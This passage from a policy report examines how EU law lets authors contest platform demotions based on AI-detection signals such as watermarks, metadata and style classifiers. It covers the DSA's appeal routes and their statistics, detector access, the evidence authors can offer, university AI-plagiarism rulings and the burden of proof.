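The DSA does not separate these levels explicitly. Leerssen criticises it for tying notice, explanation and appeal together, so that a platform owes a new account the same treatment as an established one. He suggests that a bare notice could be worthwhile even where a full explanation would be too risky. The EU's platform-to-business regulation offers a model. It lets search engines withhold details that would, with reasonable certainty, allow people to manipulate results to the detriment of consumers. A similar exception in the DSA for scores and thresholds would be sensible, and better than one for new accounts, because newcomers depend most on recommendations. Even now, Article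 17 requires only information as specific as is reasonably possible, so a platform could argue that it can omit the score if it names the rule and the signal.

### Why the kind of signal matters

Naming the watermark in a demotion notice helps an honest author a great deal. If the notice tells the nurse who wrote in Polish that the platform found Claude's mark in her article, she can explain that Claude translated it and show the original. A spammer learns that he should paraphrase the text or use a model that leaves no mark, but Anthropic has already published that paraphrasing can remove its watermark. Unlimited access to the detector would help a spammer more, because he could test each paraphrase until the mark disappeared.

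Similarly, a photographer who knows that the platform relied on metadata can check her file, while an evader can strip the metadata whether or not he gets a notice. Instagram's warnings before publication even let him check whether the stripping worked. Meta apparently accepts this risk.

When a platform uses a style classifier, it should name the method but withhold most of the details. Once the essayist knows that the decision rested on style alone, she can answer with her drafts and version history. A list of the suspicious features, such as evenly long paragraphs and certain stock phrases, would add little to that defence. She could only use it to rewrite her essay to suit the software, although she had done nothing wrong. The campaigner could put the same list into his prompt and have every future post avoid those features.

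Keeping the list secret will not protect a style classifier for long, though. LinkedIn has already named one pattern, and people can find others by comparing posts that did well with posts that did not. Stein and colleagues advised Facebook to rely on features that are hard for attackers to change, and gave text patterns as an example of easy ones. The campaigner can easily change his wording, but to hide the fact that 300 posts a day come from one operation he would need many believable accounts, different internet connections and a slower pace. A platform that looked for those signs could tell the essayist exactly why it had demoted her essay without making the campaigner's work much easier.

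## What happens when an author appeals?

An author in the EU who learns that a platform has demoted her post can complain to the platform, take the dispute to an independent body, complain to a regulator or go to court. Platforms reverse about 30% of the decisions that users appeal. Independent bodies side with users more often, but they cannot force a platform to comply. No platform or dispute body seems to have published figures for demotions based on a provenance signal, so the figures below mostly cover removed posts, suspended accounts and posts that a platform refused to take down.

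| Route under the DSA | Who decides | Time to a decision | Is the result binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal complaint (Article 20) | The platform | No fixed limit | Yes, if the platform reverses itself |
| Out-of-court dispute settlement (Article 21) | A certified independent body | Normally up to 90 days | No |
| Complaint to the regulator (Article 53) | A national regulator | No fixed limit | Its orders are, but they may not settle the author's own case |
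| Court | A judge | Months or years | Yes |

### Complaining to the platform

Article 20 requires online platforms to offer a free electronic complaint system for at least six months from the day they inform the author of a decision. If a platform demotes an essay without telling the author, the six months never begin.

The complaint system must be easy to use and let people submit precise, well-supported complaints. If a complaint gives the platform sufficient grounds to think its decision was wrong, the platform must reverse the decision without undue delay. Either way, it must send the author a reasoned answer and tell her about other routes for redress. Under Article 20(6), qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them by automated means alone.

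Suppose the essayist receives a proper statement of reasons about the watermark and replies that she wrote the essay and used a model to correct the grammar. Under Article 20, a person at the platform should take part in comparing her explanation with the rule, and the answer should address what she said. A reply that the essay "violates our policies" would not be a reasoned decision.

Article 20 lets authors complain about the same restrictions that entitle them to a notice, so an author cannot use it to contest ordinary ranking that put her essay low in the feed.

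Articles 20 and 21 exempt companies with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, unless the Commission has designated their service as a very large platform. Meta, LinkedIn and Snapchat are far too large to qualify. Article 17 has no such exemption, so a small essay site must explain a demotion to the author but doesn't have to consider her appeal. She could still sue, or complain to the regulator if the site gives no explanation.

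### What a 30% reversal rate can mean

The European Commission reported in February 2026 that users had appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems since the DSA took effect, and platforms had reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million. Platforms must also publish how many complaints they receive and the median time they take to decide them. The Commission's figures combine demotions with removals and suspensions, so they don't show how often appeals against demotion succeed.

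Even 165 million appeals are few compared with the number of restrictions. Platforms filed 131 million statements of reasons in ten days of November 2023. At that pace, they would file 165 million in less than two weeks, whereas the appeals were made over more than two years. The comparison is rough because 52% of those statements came from Google Shopping (Kaushal et al.), and sellers may appeal less often than people who post on social networks.

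People choose whether to appeal, and those with a good case have more reason to do so, so the 30% is not an error rate. The table compares three invented platforms that each demote 10,000 posts as AI-made.

| | Platform A | Platform B | Platform C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong demotions | 500 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Appeals by wrongly demoted authors | 200 (40%) | 500 (10%) | 500 (10%) |
| Appeals by correctly demoted authors | 190 (2%) | 500 (10%) | 500 (10%) |
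| Wrong demotions that reviewers reverse | 200 | 500 | 100 |
| Reversal rate | 51% | 50% | 10% |

Platform A is right 95% of the time, but its reversal rate is high because wrongly demoted authors appeal much more often than correctly demoted ones. Platform B is wrong half the time and has almost the same reversal rate. Platform C makes as many mistakes as B, but its reviewers usually confirm the software's decisions, so it has the lowest reversal rate and would look best by that measure even though it is the worst of the three.

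An outsider needs an audit of decisions that nobody appealed to tell these cases apart. In general, if a share e of the decisions is wrong, wrongly treated authors appeal with probability a, and the others appeal with probability b, the share of appeals with merit is

ea / [ea + (1 − e)b]

The result equals the error rate e only if a and b are the same.

Reversal rates also leave out photographers who add a false AI label to a genuine picture to regain their reach quickly, because they never appeal.

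### Meta's complaint form

Until recently, the Commission's main criticism of Meta's appeals was about the form. In preliminary findings of October 2025, it said that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain why they were appealing or provide supporting evidence. This makes an appeal almost useless to an author whose work was wrongly flagged as AI. A photographer could press a button to disagree, but she could not attach her original file or write that she had only removed a speck of dust.

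Meta made commitments instead of contesting the findings to the end. It will add a text box and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* states that these commitments became legally binding on 30 November 2026 and that Meta has four months to carry them out.

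Meta announced its penalty for unlabelled AI images two days later. If Meta takes the full four months, and if it reviews AI flags through the same complaint system, then until the end of March 2027 people wrongly penalised under the new rule may not be able to explain themselves when they appeal.

The Commission opened the case in April 2024, so the improved form will arrive almost three years later. The Commission told Ströbele Romero (*Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, 2026) that ending the case did not mean it had found Meta compliant, and that it could open new proceedings. It currently has no proceedings open on Meta's content moderation and complaint routes, although its investigation into the visibility of political content continues.

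Better forms will help only if someone considers what users submit. Martha Dimitratou, who runs the campaign group Repro Uncensored, wants Meta to explain who will examine the evidence users attach and what part automation will play. Her group documented more than 700 reports of restrictions across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them in EU countries, and says that most account holders who sought redress under the DSA failed. Most people who contact a campaign group have had appeals go badly, so these reports are evidence that the problem exists but not of how common it is.

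### Does a person read the complaint?

Meta announced in March 2026 that AI systems would take over more of its moderation and that people would keep a central role in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against account deactivation. A photographer who appeals because Meta stopped recommending one of her pictures can't assume that her case counts as critical. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, asked Meta whether it guarantees human oversight of appeals, and how an appeal can work if the system that made the mistake also judges the complaint. Meta did not answer either question.

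One user she interviewed, the Berlin journalist Fran Soza Martínez, lost a Facebook account and the two Instagram accounts linked to it. When he clicked on the link to appeal, Meta told him it was reviewing his documents, although he had not submitted any. Another, Ann Austin, who founded the arts platform PRAZZLE Arts, paid for Meta's verified subscriptions because they promise access to human support. Austin spoke to a person once, but that person could not help. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, similarly reports that the only way to appeal a mistaken ban is often through more AI.

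These accounts concern suspensions, and a few bad experiences do not prove that Meta breaks Article 20(6). But the rule is hard to enforce from outside, because an author who receives a standard rejection cannot tell whether anyone read her complaint. In January 2026 the Commission received a written question from the European Parliament, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026), about how it checks compliance with the ban on fully automated complaint decisions. The DSA's public database does not help either, because, as Kaushal and colleagues noted, it has no field for the information about redress that every statement of reasons must contain.

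Under Article 20(6), a platform could also have software draft every rejection and an employee approve fifty a minute, then argue that it had not decided by automated means alone. The Amsterdam court's test for human involvement in Danny Mekić's data protection case would rule this out. That test comes from the GDPR, and courts might not apply it to complaints under the DSA, though they should. LinkedIn now uses a classifier to pick out generic posts, so an appeal there could be the first time a person checks whether the essay is generic. In November 2023, LinkedIn reported to the database that it automated none of its decisions.

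### What a reviewer can check

There appears to be no research on how often moderators overrule AI-text detectors, but there is good reason to expect them to defer. People are not very good at recognising AI writing, so a moderator who reads only the text has little evidence to weigh against the detector's score.

The hypothetical detector from earlier catches 94% of AI-made posts and wrongly flags 6% of human ones. Suppose everyone it flags appeals, and a reviewer ignores the score, reads each post and clears the ones that seem human to her. Assume she judges correctly 68% of the time, about as often as the admissions officers whose guesses Isley and colleagues compared with GPTZero's.

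| AI-made posts per 1,000 | Flagged human posts she clears | Flagged AI posts she clears | Share of cleared posts that are human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 24 of 36 | 120 of 376 | 17% |
| 50 | 39 of 57 | 15 of 47 | 72% |

Where AI posts are common, she clears two-thirds of the wrongly flagged authors, but she also clears five AI posts for every human one. A manager who saw these results would tell her to trust the software, and the 36 innocent authors would lose their appeals. Where AI posts are rare, her judgment is much more useful. Both rows probably overstate her accuracy, because the human posts that the detector wrongly flagged tend to read like AI, and she is likely to misjudge them too.

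So a reviewer needs something other than her impression of the prose. Running the same detector again on the same text will normally produce the same score, which confirms only that the software is consistent. She could check some things without the author's help:

- whether the text is long enough, and in a language the detector handles well
- how far the score was above the threshold
- whether an unrelated detector agrees
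- whether the account posts at a speed no person could manage
- whether the rule covers what the signal shows, for example corrected grammar

The last check needs no technical skill and would settle many cases. Suppose a platform's rule targets essays that AI wrote, and the only evidence is a watermark that a translation or heavy edit could also have produced. The reviewer should then conclude that the platform has not shown a violation, without having to decide who wrote the essay.

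If the only evidence is a style score, none of these checks can establish that a person wrote the text. The reviewer then depends on what the author can supply, such as drafts, and needs a rule for cases that remain uncertain. The DSA does not specify how sure a platform must be before it rejects a complaint about authorship. A platform that tells reviewers to uphold the automated decision unless the author proves it wrong will reject complaints from many honest authors who kept no drafts.

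Signed metadata gives a reviewer more information if the platform shows her the record itself. She can then see which program added the AI entry and check whether it describes a small edit or the generation of a whole image.

### Review routes for AI labels

Meta lets creators contest an AI flag on an image or, through Account Status, on a whole Instagram profile. As reported, its announcements of these reviews include no time limit, no description of the evidence that would persuade a reviewer and no commitment that a person will decide. The reports also don't explain what happens to a post if its appeal succeeds after its audience has moved on.

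Since 2024, YouTube has asked creators to disclose realistic altered or synthetic video, and it can add the label itself. It is less clear how a creator can contest a label that YouTube added by mistake. A spokesperson defending the company's appeals system to Courthouse News cited creators' ability to challenge "video removals", which are separate from labeling decisions.

The DSA may not fill this gap. Article 20 covers restrictions on visibility, payments, the service and accounts, and a label that doesn't reduce a video's reach is not clearly any of these. A cook whose hand-edited videos are falsely labelled as AI, as Nikolai Savic's were on TikTok, might therefore have no right to complain unless he can show that the label also reduced his views or income. He could argue that a label implying a video is fake works like a warning screen, which Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in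 Dublin, treats as a restriction.

### Taking the dispute outside the platform

If the platform rejects the complaint or ignores it, the author can choose any certified out-of-court body that covers her platform and type of dispute. Eleven such bodies were operating by September 2026, all free for users (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026, *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*). The platform pays whether it wins or loses. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 for very complex cases.

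Dispute bodies differ in the platforms and types of dispute they cover. Appeals Centre Europe has accepted disputes about demotion since March 2026, but as of its latest full report it covered only Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. An essayist on LinkedIn would need another body, such as User Rights in Berlin. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), which opened in September, takes only disputes about illegal content, so it could not help someone whose essay broke a platform's own rule on AI text.

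Appeals Centre Europe accepts demotion disputes only if the platform imposed the restriction in the last six months, whereas the period for an internal complaint starts when the platform tells the author. An author who discovers a hidden demotion after seven months may therefore be too late for Appeals Centre Europe but still able to complain to the platform.

Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which 12,400 were eligible, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). By the end of March it had made 10,285 decisions, taking 65 days on average. The share that went against the platform depends heavily on which decisions one counts.

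| Decisions counted | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|
| All decisions, including default decisions | 88% |
| Decisions after reviewing the content | 59% |
| Only removed posts, after review | 52% |
| Only suspended accounts, after review | 35% |

Default decisions account for most of the gap. If a platform doesn't supply the content within 30 days, the Appeals Centre may find for the user without seeing it, as it did in 7,378 cases, or 72% of the total. A default decision is evidence that the platform didn't cooperate, but it doesn't establish whether the platform's original decision was right. The 59% is also a poor guide for a demoted author, because most of the reviewed cases were complaints that a platform had left harmful posts online. The 52% for removed posts is closer to her situation, although those removals involved rules on subjects such as nudity and hate speech, which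 a reviewer can judge by looking at the post.

Selection affects these figures as well. Three civil society groups that monitor hate speech submitted over 1,000 of the reviewed disputes and won 68% of them. Such groups know the rules and choose their cases, so their success rate reflects how often platforms were wrong in strong cases.

The caseload has grown quickly. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) counts 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026, which overlaps with the earlier period by six months. The Centre overturned 74% of the decisions it could review, up from 59%. Platforms may have become worse at moderating, but the mix of cases has also changed. Fraud and scams became the largest category of cases in the second half of the period, and platforms had already lost 80% of the first 45 such cases.

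User Rights has a similar record. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that it received 8,749 cases in 2025 and rejected 4,281 as inadmissible. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in presenting the system as worthwhile, though they are open about its failures. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases, and in 72.1% of those where it examined the substance. About half of the rejected cases fell outside Article 21. An author who merely suspects a demotion could easily have her case rejected on the same ground, because she can't identify a decision to review.

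### What the bodies cannot see or enforce

Platforms often fail to give dispute settlement bodies the material they need. User Rights decided 66% of its disputes about restricted content on the basis of missing information, counting only disputes where it expected the platform to provide the material. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. Google supplied two of the more than 850 items that Appeals Centre Europe requested from it over the latest year. YouTube, which Google owns, had earlier said it could not share content without an agreement that protected users' privacy. It has since signed one, so privacy can no longer be the whole explanation.

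A demoted essay is still online, so the dispute body can read it by following a link, but it would lack the platform's record of why it acted. Without the signal, the score and the category, the body would be in the same position as a moderator who has only the prose to go on. CEAH, another certified body, complained that some platforms sent only brief, standardised or abstract submissions. A statement that "our systems detected AI-generated content" would fit that description. A dispute body should treat such a statement as no evidence and decide for the author.

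Dispute bodies would also benefit from access to watermark detectors. AI companies already give access to verified experts such as fact-checkers, and a certified body that has to rule on a watermark has at least as good a reason to get it.

The closest published case is the reverse of an author's appeal. In March 2026 the non-profit International Media Support complained that TikTok had left up a video in which AI had altered a newsreader's speech to mislead viewers about the war in Ukraine. Appeals Centre Europe found that the video broke TikTok's policy on AI-generated content, but TikTok had not acted on the ruling by mid-April. The case shows that a dispute body will apply a platform's AI rules, though the manipulation was obvious. The Appeals Centre's full report describes no dispute in which an author said that a platform had wrongly taken her work for AI. This is unsurprising, since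 the Centre began accepting demotion cases only in the report's final month.

Winning does not guarantee a result either. According to User Rights, TikTok ended up treating content as the rulings recommended in close to 90% of cases and Meta in around 13%, including cases where the ruling agreed with the platform. Users got what they asked for 69% of the time at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and less than 7% at Meta. Many of them succeeded before any ruling, because the platform corrected itself first in 35.8% of completed cases. On these figures, an essayist in a dispute with LinkedIn has a reasonable chance of success, while a photographer in a dispute with Meta will probably see no change even after winning.

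The EU deliberately made these rulings non-binding. Before the DSA, the researchers Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested outside dispute settlement in a laboratory game that imitated content moderation. The process made platforms' decisions more accurate, but in their version the ruling was binding and users paid a fee, refunded if they won. The system in use has neither feature. Sullivan and colleagues explain that lawmakers dropped the binding effect because they feared creating a private court system, and that competition between the dispute settlement bodies then drove users' fees to zero.

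Sullivan and colleagues argue that free disputes reward quantity over quality. They work with a group of online platforms, which pay for the disputes, but their argument has some merit because a small refundable fee would discourage hopeless cases. The fee would not fix missing content or ignored rulings, which seem to be the larger problems for users with good cases.

### Regulators and courts

An author can complain to the regulator in her own country, which passes the complaint on if the platform has its EU base elsewhere (Ireland for Meta and LinkedIn). The regulator decides whether the platform broke the DSA and is unlikely to rule on who wrote an essay. A complaint therefore suits procedural failures, such as a missing notice or an appeal that nobody read. The process is slow and selective. Germany's regulator received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025, most often about restrictions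 without adequate reasons, and opened 26 proceedings, according to InternetUA's *Ваш акаунт в Instagram можуть заблокувати без пояснень* (2026). One proceeding can cover many similar complaints, so those 26 may have addressed a larger number of them.

Only a court can bind a platform in an individual case, and an author can sue at any stage without first trying the other routes. Mekić's case against X was unusually easy to prove because X admitted the restriction. Leerssen warns that users who sue over subtler demotions may struggle to prove that a restriction exists. If LinkedIn denied demoting the hospital essay, its author would need LinkedIn's own records, which she could first request under the GDPR.

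If she got past that obstacle, the Amsterdam court's reasoning about reach would help her. The court observed that Mekić's roughly 20,000 followers were a small fraction of X's 64 million users, which made being visible to everyone else an important part of the service. Platforms that demote AI content tend to stress that followers can still see the post. A newcomer with eighty contacts could cite the court's reasoning and reply that almost none of the people she hoped to reach already followed her.

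## How can an author prove that a text is their own?

An author can rarely prove outright that a text is her own, because nobody watched her write it. She can often show how the text developed, and the best evidence is usually a draft she saved before anyone accused her. A platform's watermark result is harder to rebut, because she may be unable to reproduce it.

### What the Code of Practice offers an accused author

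The European Commission's Code of Practice requires AI companies that sign it to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, such as text for pasting into a posting box. The watermark may be less reliable in such text than in very long text, so companies may restrict their text detectors to verified experts.

The Code's list of experts who can apply for access includes regulators, law enforcement, news organisations, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions and civil society groups. An author does not qualify just by being accused. If she writes for a newspaper, the paper could apply for her. A student is worse off, because the university that accuses him can apply and he cannot. The restriction should last only until more reliable detectors exist, but the Code sets no date.

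Other parts of the Code could help her:

| What signatories must provide | How it could help an author | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Results that show which kind of mark the detector found, where feasible | She knows what evidence to collect | The platform need not pass this on |
| On request, a signed result with a timestamp, the detector's identity and a hash of the text | She can check that someone tested her exact text | It doesn't show that the detector was right |
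| Error rates measured on texts of varied length and subject | A reviewer can judge how much a result is worth | The Code sets no maximum rate and no clear duty to publish |
| A common way to query detectors by 2 February 2027 | A reviewer could check several companies' marks at once | Companies may still restrict who can check text |

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a text. The same text always produces the same code, and changing even one comma produces a different code. If the platform sends the essayist its signed result, she can use the hash to confirm, without access to the detector, that the platform tested the exact essay she posted. She needs to keep an exact copy, because the AI company must delete the submitted text after the check.

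The provision that would help her most is optional. It allows companies to report what proportion of a text their system generated or changed, and where. A result showing the mark in two of fifteen paragraphs would support her account far better than a bare "watermark found". The technology exists in some form. Google's *SynthID Detector* describes a portal, launched in 2025, that highlights the parts of an upload most likely to carry a mark.

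The Code does not govern what a platform does with a result, so a platform could demote an essay because of a positive result alone and still comply.

### Who can use the detectors now

The three companies whose marks an author is most likely to meet let anyone check files, but not text.

| Company | What anyone can check | Who can check text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Files with Claude's Content Credentials | Eligible organisations and some businesses, on request |
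| Google | Images, video and audio | Its public detector page mentions no option for text |
| OpenAI | Images and audio | Approved researchers and expert organisations, case by case |

Anthropic runs its text detector as a private preview and plans to widen access, but gives no date. Its examples of eligible organisations do not include online platforms. If a platform tells an author that it found Claude's mark in her essay, she can reasonably ask how it obtained the result.

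Google's detector began with a waitlist for journalists, media professionals and researchers. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, anyone can now use it on media files. OpenAI has also moved faster on media than on text. Its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a public tool for images, which OpenAI later extended to audio. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a watermark for ChatGPT text in the EU. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

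Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI kept its text detector off the public web because it can miss watermarks and report false ones. The tool reports only whether it finds a watermark. In OpenAI's tests on psychology texts, with a target of 1% false positives, it found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token ones. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

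These figures limit how much access would help an author. Suppose a reviewer thinks a 400-token post is equally likely to come from a person or from a marked version of ChatGPT. If people post ChatGPT's text unedited, a clean result lowers the probability of AI origin from 50% to about 5%. If they change enough words to bring detection down to 17%, a clean result lowers it only to about 46%. A clean result is even weaker evidence when the text could have been generated outside the EU, where OpenAI doesn't mark ChatGPT text by default.

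Public access to detection tools would be more useful to an author whose text carries an unexpected mark, since she could find out before posting. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher, was "disappointed" at the lack of effective public tools.

### Drafts, recordings and other evidence

An author can offer several kinds of evidence that don't depend on a detector, but each kind is unavailable to some authors, often through no fault of their own.

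| Evidence | What it can show | Cost in privacy and effort | Who may lack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts and version history | How the text grew, and what it said before a model changed it | Little effort if software saves them, but they expose notes and abandoned ideas | People who write in the posting box or on paper |
| A recording of the writing process | Which words the author typed or pasted, and when | Constant monitoring, which must start before the first sentence | Anyone who didn't expect an accusation |
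| A signed credential for human work | Who vouched for the text, and when | A signing tool, and often the author's anonymity | Anonymous authors, and anyone whose platform accepts only pasted text |
| Testimony | That the author can explain the text, or that someone saw her write it | Time, and the witnesses' privacy | People who work alone or struggle with questioning |
| Earlier writing | That the text fits the author's style and knowledge | Finding old work and linking it to her name | New writers, and people trying a new genre or language |

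A version history is most persuasive when it shows work that a cheat would have no reason to do, such as an abandoned opening or a figure that changed after a phone call. A history that shows 1,200 words pasted in at once doesn't prove AI use, since the author may have written them in another program, but it doesn't support her claim either. Drafts are easy to fake, because anyone can ask a chatbot for a rougher version of its own essay. A copy that the author emailed to a friend last week is better evidence than a file on her computer, because she can change the file's date.

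Drafts can also expose other people. If a nurse spoke to the essayist in confidence, early versions might contain the nurse's name. The essayist could remove it before sending the drafts to the platform, but altering them would weaken them as evidence that she wrote the essay.

Recording software goes further by logging every keystroke and paste. It would catch someone who pasted in a chatbot's answer but not someone who read it off a phone and typed it out. If platforms came to expect such recordings, writers would have to accept monitoring of everything they wrote to defend the occasional piece, which seems excessive when the penalty is a demoted post.

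A signed credential only records who made a claim of authorship, and a person can sign a chatbot's essay as easily as her own. The credential is stronger evidence when the signer has a reputation to lose, for example when a newspaper vouches for a columnist. Signing a draft with a trustworthy timestamp also shows that the draft existed by that time.

Testimony includes the author's own answers to questions. In a case before Maastricht University's examination appeals board, the faculty argued that a student could not answer questions about her paper or explain its key concepts, and that her written language was far better than her spoken language. Questions about content are the better test. The essayist should be able to say where her figure for ambulance times came from and why she left out the council's reply. The gap between speech and writing is weak evidence because most people write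 better than they speak, especially in a second language, when writing gives them time to look words up.

Earlier writing is most useful against a style-based detector, particularly if the author published before ChatGPT's release. She can run her old essays through the same detector. Suppose its false positive rate is 1% and it flags four of her ten old essays. If the 1% rate applied to her and the results were independent, that would happen about twice in a million tries. The detector evidently reacts to the way she writes, so its flag on the new essay means little. To make this argument, she has to know which detector the platform used and be able to buy access to it. She also needs old essays, and a 19-year-old may have no essays from before 2022.

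### When the mark is genuine

The essayist who had a model correct her hospital essay doesn't deny using AI, and the mark is real, so she has to prove how much the model helped. The mark can't show this, because Claude's watermark doesn't encode the prompt or the conversation (InfoQ, 2026).

Before writing her complaint, she should compare the draft she gave the model with the version she published, which most word processors can do automatically. Anthropic acknowledges that proofreading alone can leave Claude's mark, so she cannot tell from the detector's result how much the model changed. Suppose the comparison shows that the model reworded 200 of her 1,200 words. If she had told the platform that it "only corrected the grammar", as she sincerely believed, her own draft would show that this was false. She can truthfully say that the argument, the facts and the other 1,000 words are hers,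 and that the model reworded the rest.

The conversation with the model would show what she asked for. A screenshot is easy to forge, so an export from her account would be better, and a copy the AI company supplied in reply to a data access request would be better still. She may not be able to get one, because the Code creates no general duty to keep users' prompts and she might have deleted the chat.

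Someone with access to the detector could then test both versions. If the published essay carries the mark and the draft does not, the model probably added the mark when it corrected the text. Two signed results, with a hash for each version, would let a reviewer rely on the test without repeating it. They would not rule out that another company's model wrote the draft, and no document can rule that out completely.

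### What universities have decided

Universities have faced the same questions for several years, and some of their disputes have ended in reasoned rulings. *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026), from the Eindhoven university magazine Cursor, describes the one closest to the essayist's. A marketing student in Groningen, in the Netherlands, submitted a thesis with invented entries in its bibliography. He admitted at once that he had asked ChatGPT to reorganise the list and that the errors had appeared then. An earlier version contained none of them.

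The examination board and the university's appeals board still found fraud, partly because three sources cited in the main text were missing from the bibliography and the boards took these for AI inventions too. A judge at the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, searched for the three sources online and found a matching publication for each, and the court cleared the student. His early admission and saved draft made his account credible, but he also needed a judge who was willing to check it.

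Orion Newby won his lawsuit against Adelphi University in New York State without the court having to decide who wrote his paper. Turnitin's detector had given his essay on Christianity and Islam an AI score of 100%, and Adelphi found that he had broken its rules. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) reports that he had worked with a university support programme for students with learning and neurological differences. Newsday reported that Adelphi defended Turnitin as reliable and said the professor had also relied on his own experience and the essay's content.

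The law firm Steptoe explains that Newby sued under a state procedure for challenging arbitrary decisions. In January 2026 the court rejected the university's motion to dismiss. EdScoop's *Student accused of AI plagiarism wins lawsuit against Adelphi University* quotes the court's finding that the accusation was "without valid basis and devoid of reason". The university had to clear his record. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that he had proved the work was his, with help from school tutors. His legal claim was narrower, because a student can show that a decision was arbitrary without proving authorship.

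The ombudsman for students in England and Wales upheld one complaint because a university had not properly considered the student's essay planning, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*. When the university looked again, it found no misconduct. The ombudsman also sided with an international student who got a zero after using Grammarly, a writing assistant, which the student had thought was allowed because English was not their first language.

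Two other students lost at the Council of State in the same summer as the Groningen case. Ali reported in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme* that a Dubai court upheld a master's student's dismissal over an AI-written thesis. That thesis contained fabricated references, which anyone can check for without a detector.

GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026), an unofficial list, concludes that students who win their cases win on due process, not by discrediting the detector. That fits Newby's case and the ombudsman's first one, but the evidence decided the Groningen case. Rulings are also a skewed sample, because many disputes end inside the university. For example, Wallace (2026) reports in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* that a Houston student overturned an F on appeal.

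### Who should have to prove what

Markus Goldbach, who built plagiarism-detection tools for a decade, argues in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (2026) that an accuser used to be able to produce the copied source and its date, whereas an AI detector gives a number and no explanation. He wants universities to judge how students develop and defend their work. This is sensible for a course that lasts months, but a platform has only the finished post and cannot interview every author it flags.

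The Dutch court requires solid evidence of AI fraud. A student before the appeals board of the Open Universiteit, the Dutch distance-learning university, argued from the court's earlier case law that fraud must be proven beyond reasonable doubt. That would be too strict for platforms, because losing recommendations on one post is much less serious than losing a degree. But the platform, not the author, should have to meet the lower standard, because it made the accusation, chose the detector and holds the result.

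The harm from each choice depends on how much AI content there is. Suppose the hypothetical detector catches 94% of AI-made posts and wrongly flags 6% of human ones, and everyone it flags appeals. Suppose also that 40% of the human authors can produce convincing drafts and 10% of the people who posted AI text can fake them.

| AI-made posts per 1,000 | Who must bring evidence beyond the score | Human posts still demoted | AI posts restored |
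|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | The author | 34 of 57 | 5 of 47 |
| 50 | The platform, which has none | 0 | 47 of 47 |
| 400 | The author | 22 of 36 | 38 of 376 |
| 400 | The platform, which has none | 0 | 376 of 376 |

Where AI posts are rare, requiring authors to prove they wrote their posts keeps 34 human posts demoted to keep 42 AI ones demoted, which is hard to defend. Where AI posts are common, the same requirement keeps 338 AI posts and 22 human ones demoted, and a platform could reasonably say that restoring them all would make its rule useless.

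A fair compromise is to divide the burden of proof. The platform should first show which signal it found and that what the signal can prove falls under its rule. A watermark alone would often fail this test. The author should then explain specifically how she wrote the text and provide whatever evidence she has. If her explanation is plausible, the platform should need something besides the original score to reject it, such as evidence that she posts faster than anyone could write.

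Under this approach, a missing draft should not count against her. Most people don't keep records to defend themselves against an accusation, and those who plan to deceive have more reason to prepare some. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* raises a similar worry that people may treat a watermark as a sign of wrongdoing even when the author had good reasons for using AI.

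## What would put a wrongful demotion right?

Lifting a wrongful demotion makes a post eligible for recommendation again, but it rarely brings back the audience, because most readers see a post in its first day or two. A full remedy would have to come within hours, find the post new readers, or compensate the author for the lost ones. Courts and platforms have seldom provided one. Preventing the error would help authors more, although most ways of preventing it also let more AI spam through.

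### How much of the audience a reversal recovers

Suppose that a post's daily audience halves every day, and that a demotion hides the post from almost everyone. If the platform lifts the demotion after t days, and h is the half-life in days, the share of the normal audience still to come is

2^(−t/h)

With a half-life of one day, a reversal after seven days leaves 1/128 of the audience, or 0.8%. The woman with the hospital essay would get back about 20 of her usual 2,500 readers. Longer-lived posts recover more:

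| Time until the reversal | Half-life of 1 day | Half-life of 7 days | Half-life of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% | 91% | 98% |
| 5 days (X's review of Danny Mekić's account) | 3% | 61% | 89% |
| 7 days | 0.8% | 50% | 85% |
| 65 days (average at Appeals Centre Europe) | Practically none | 0.2% | 22% |

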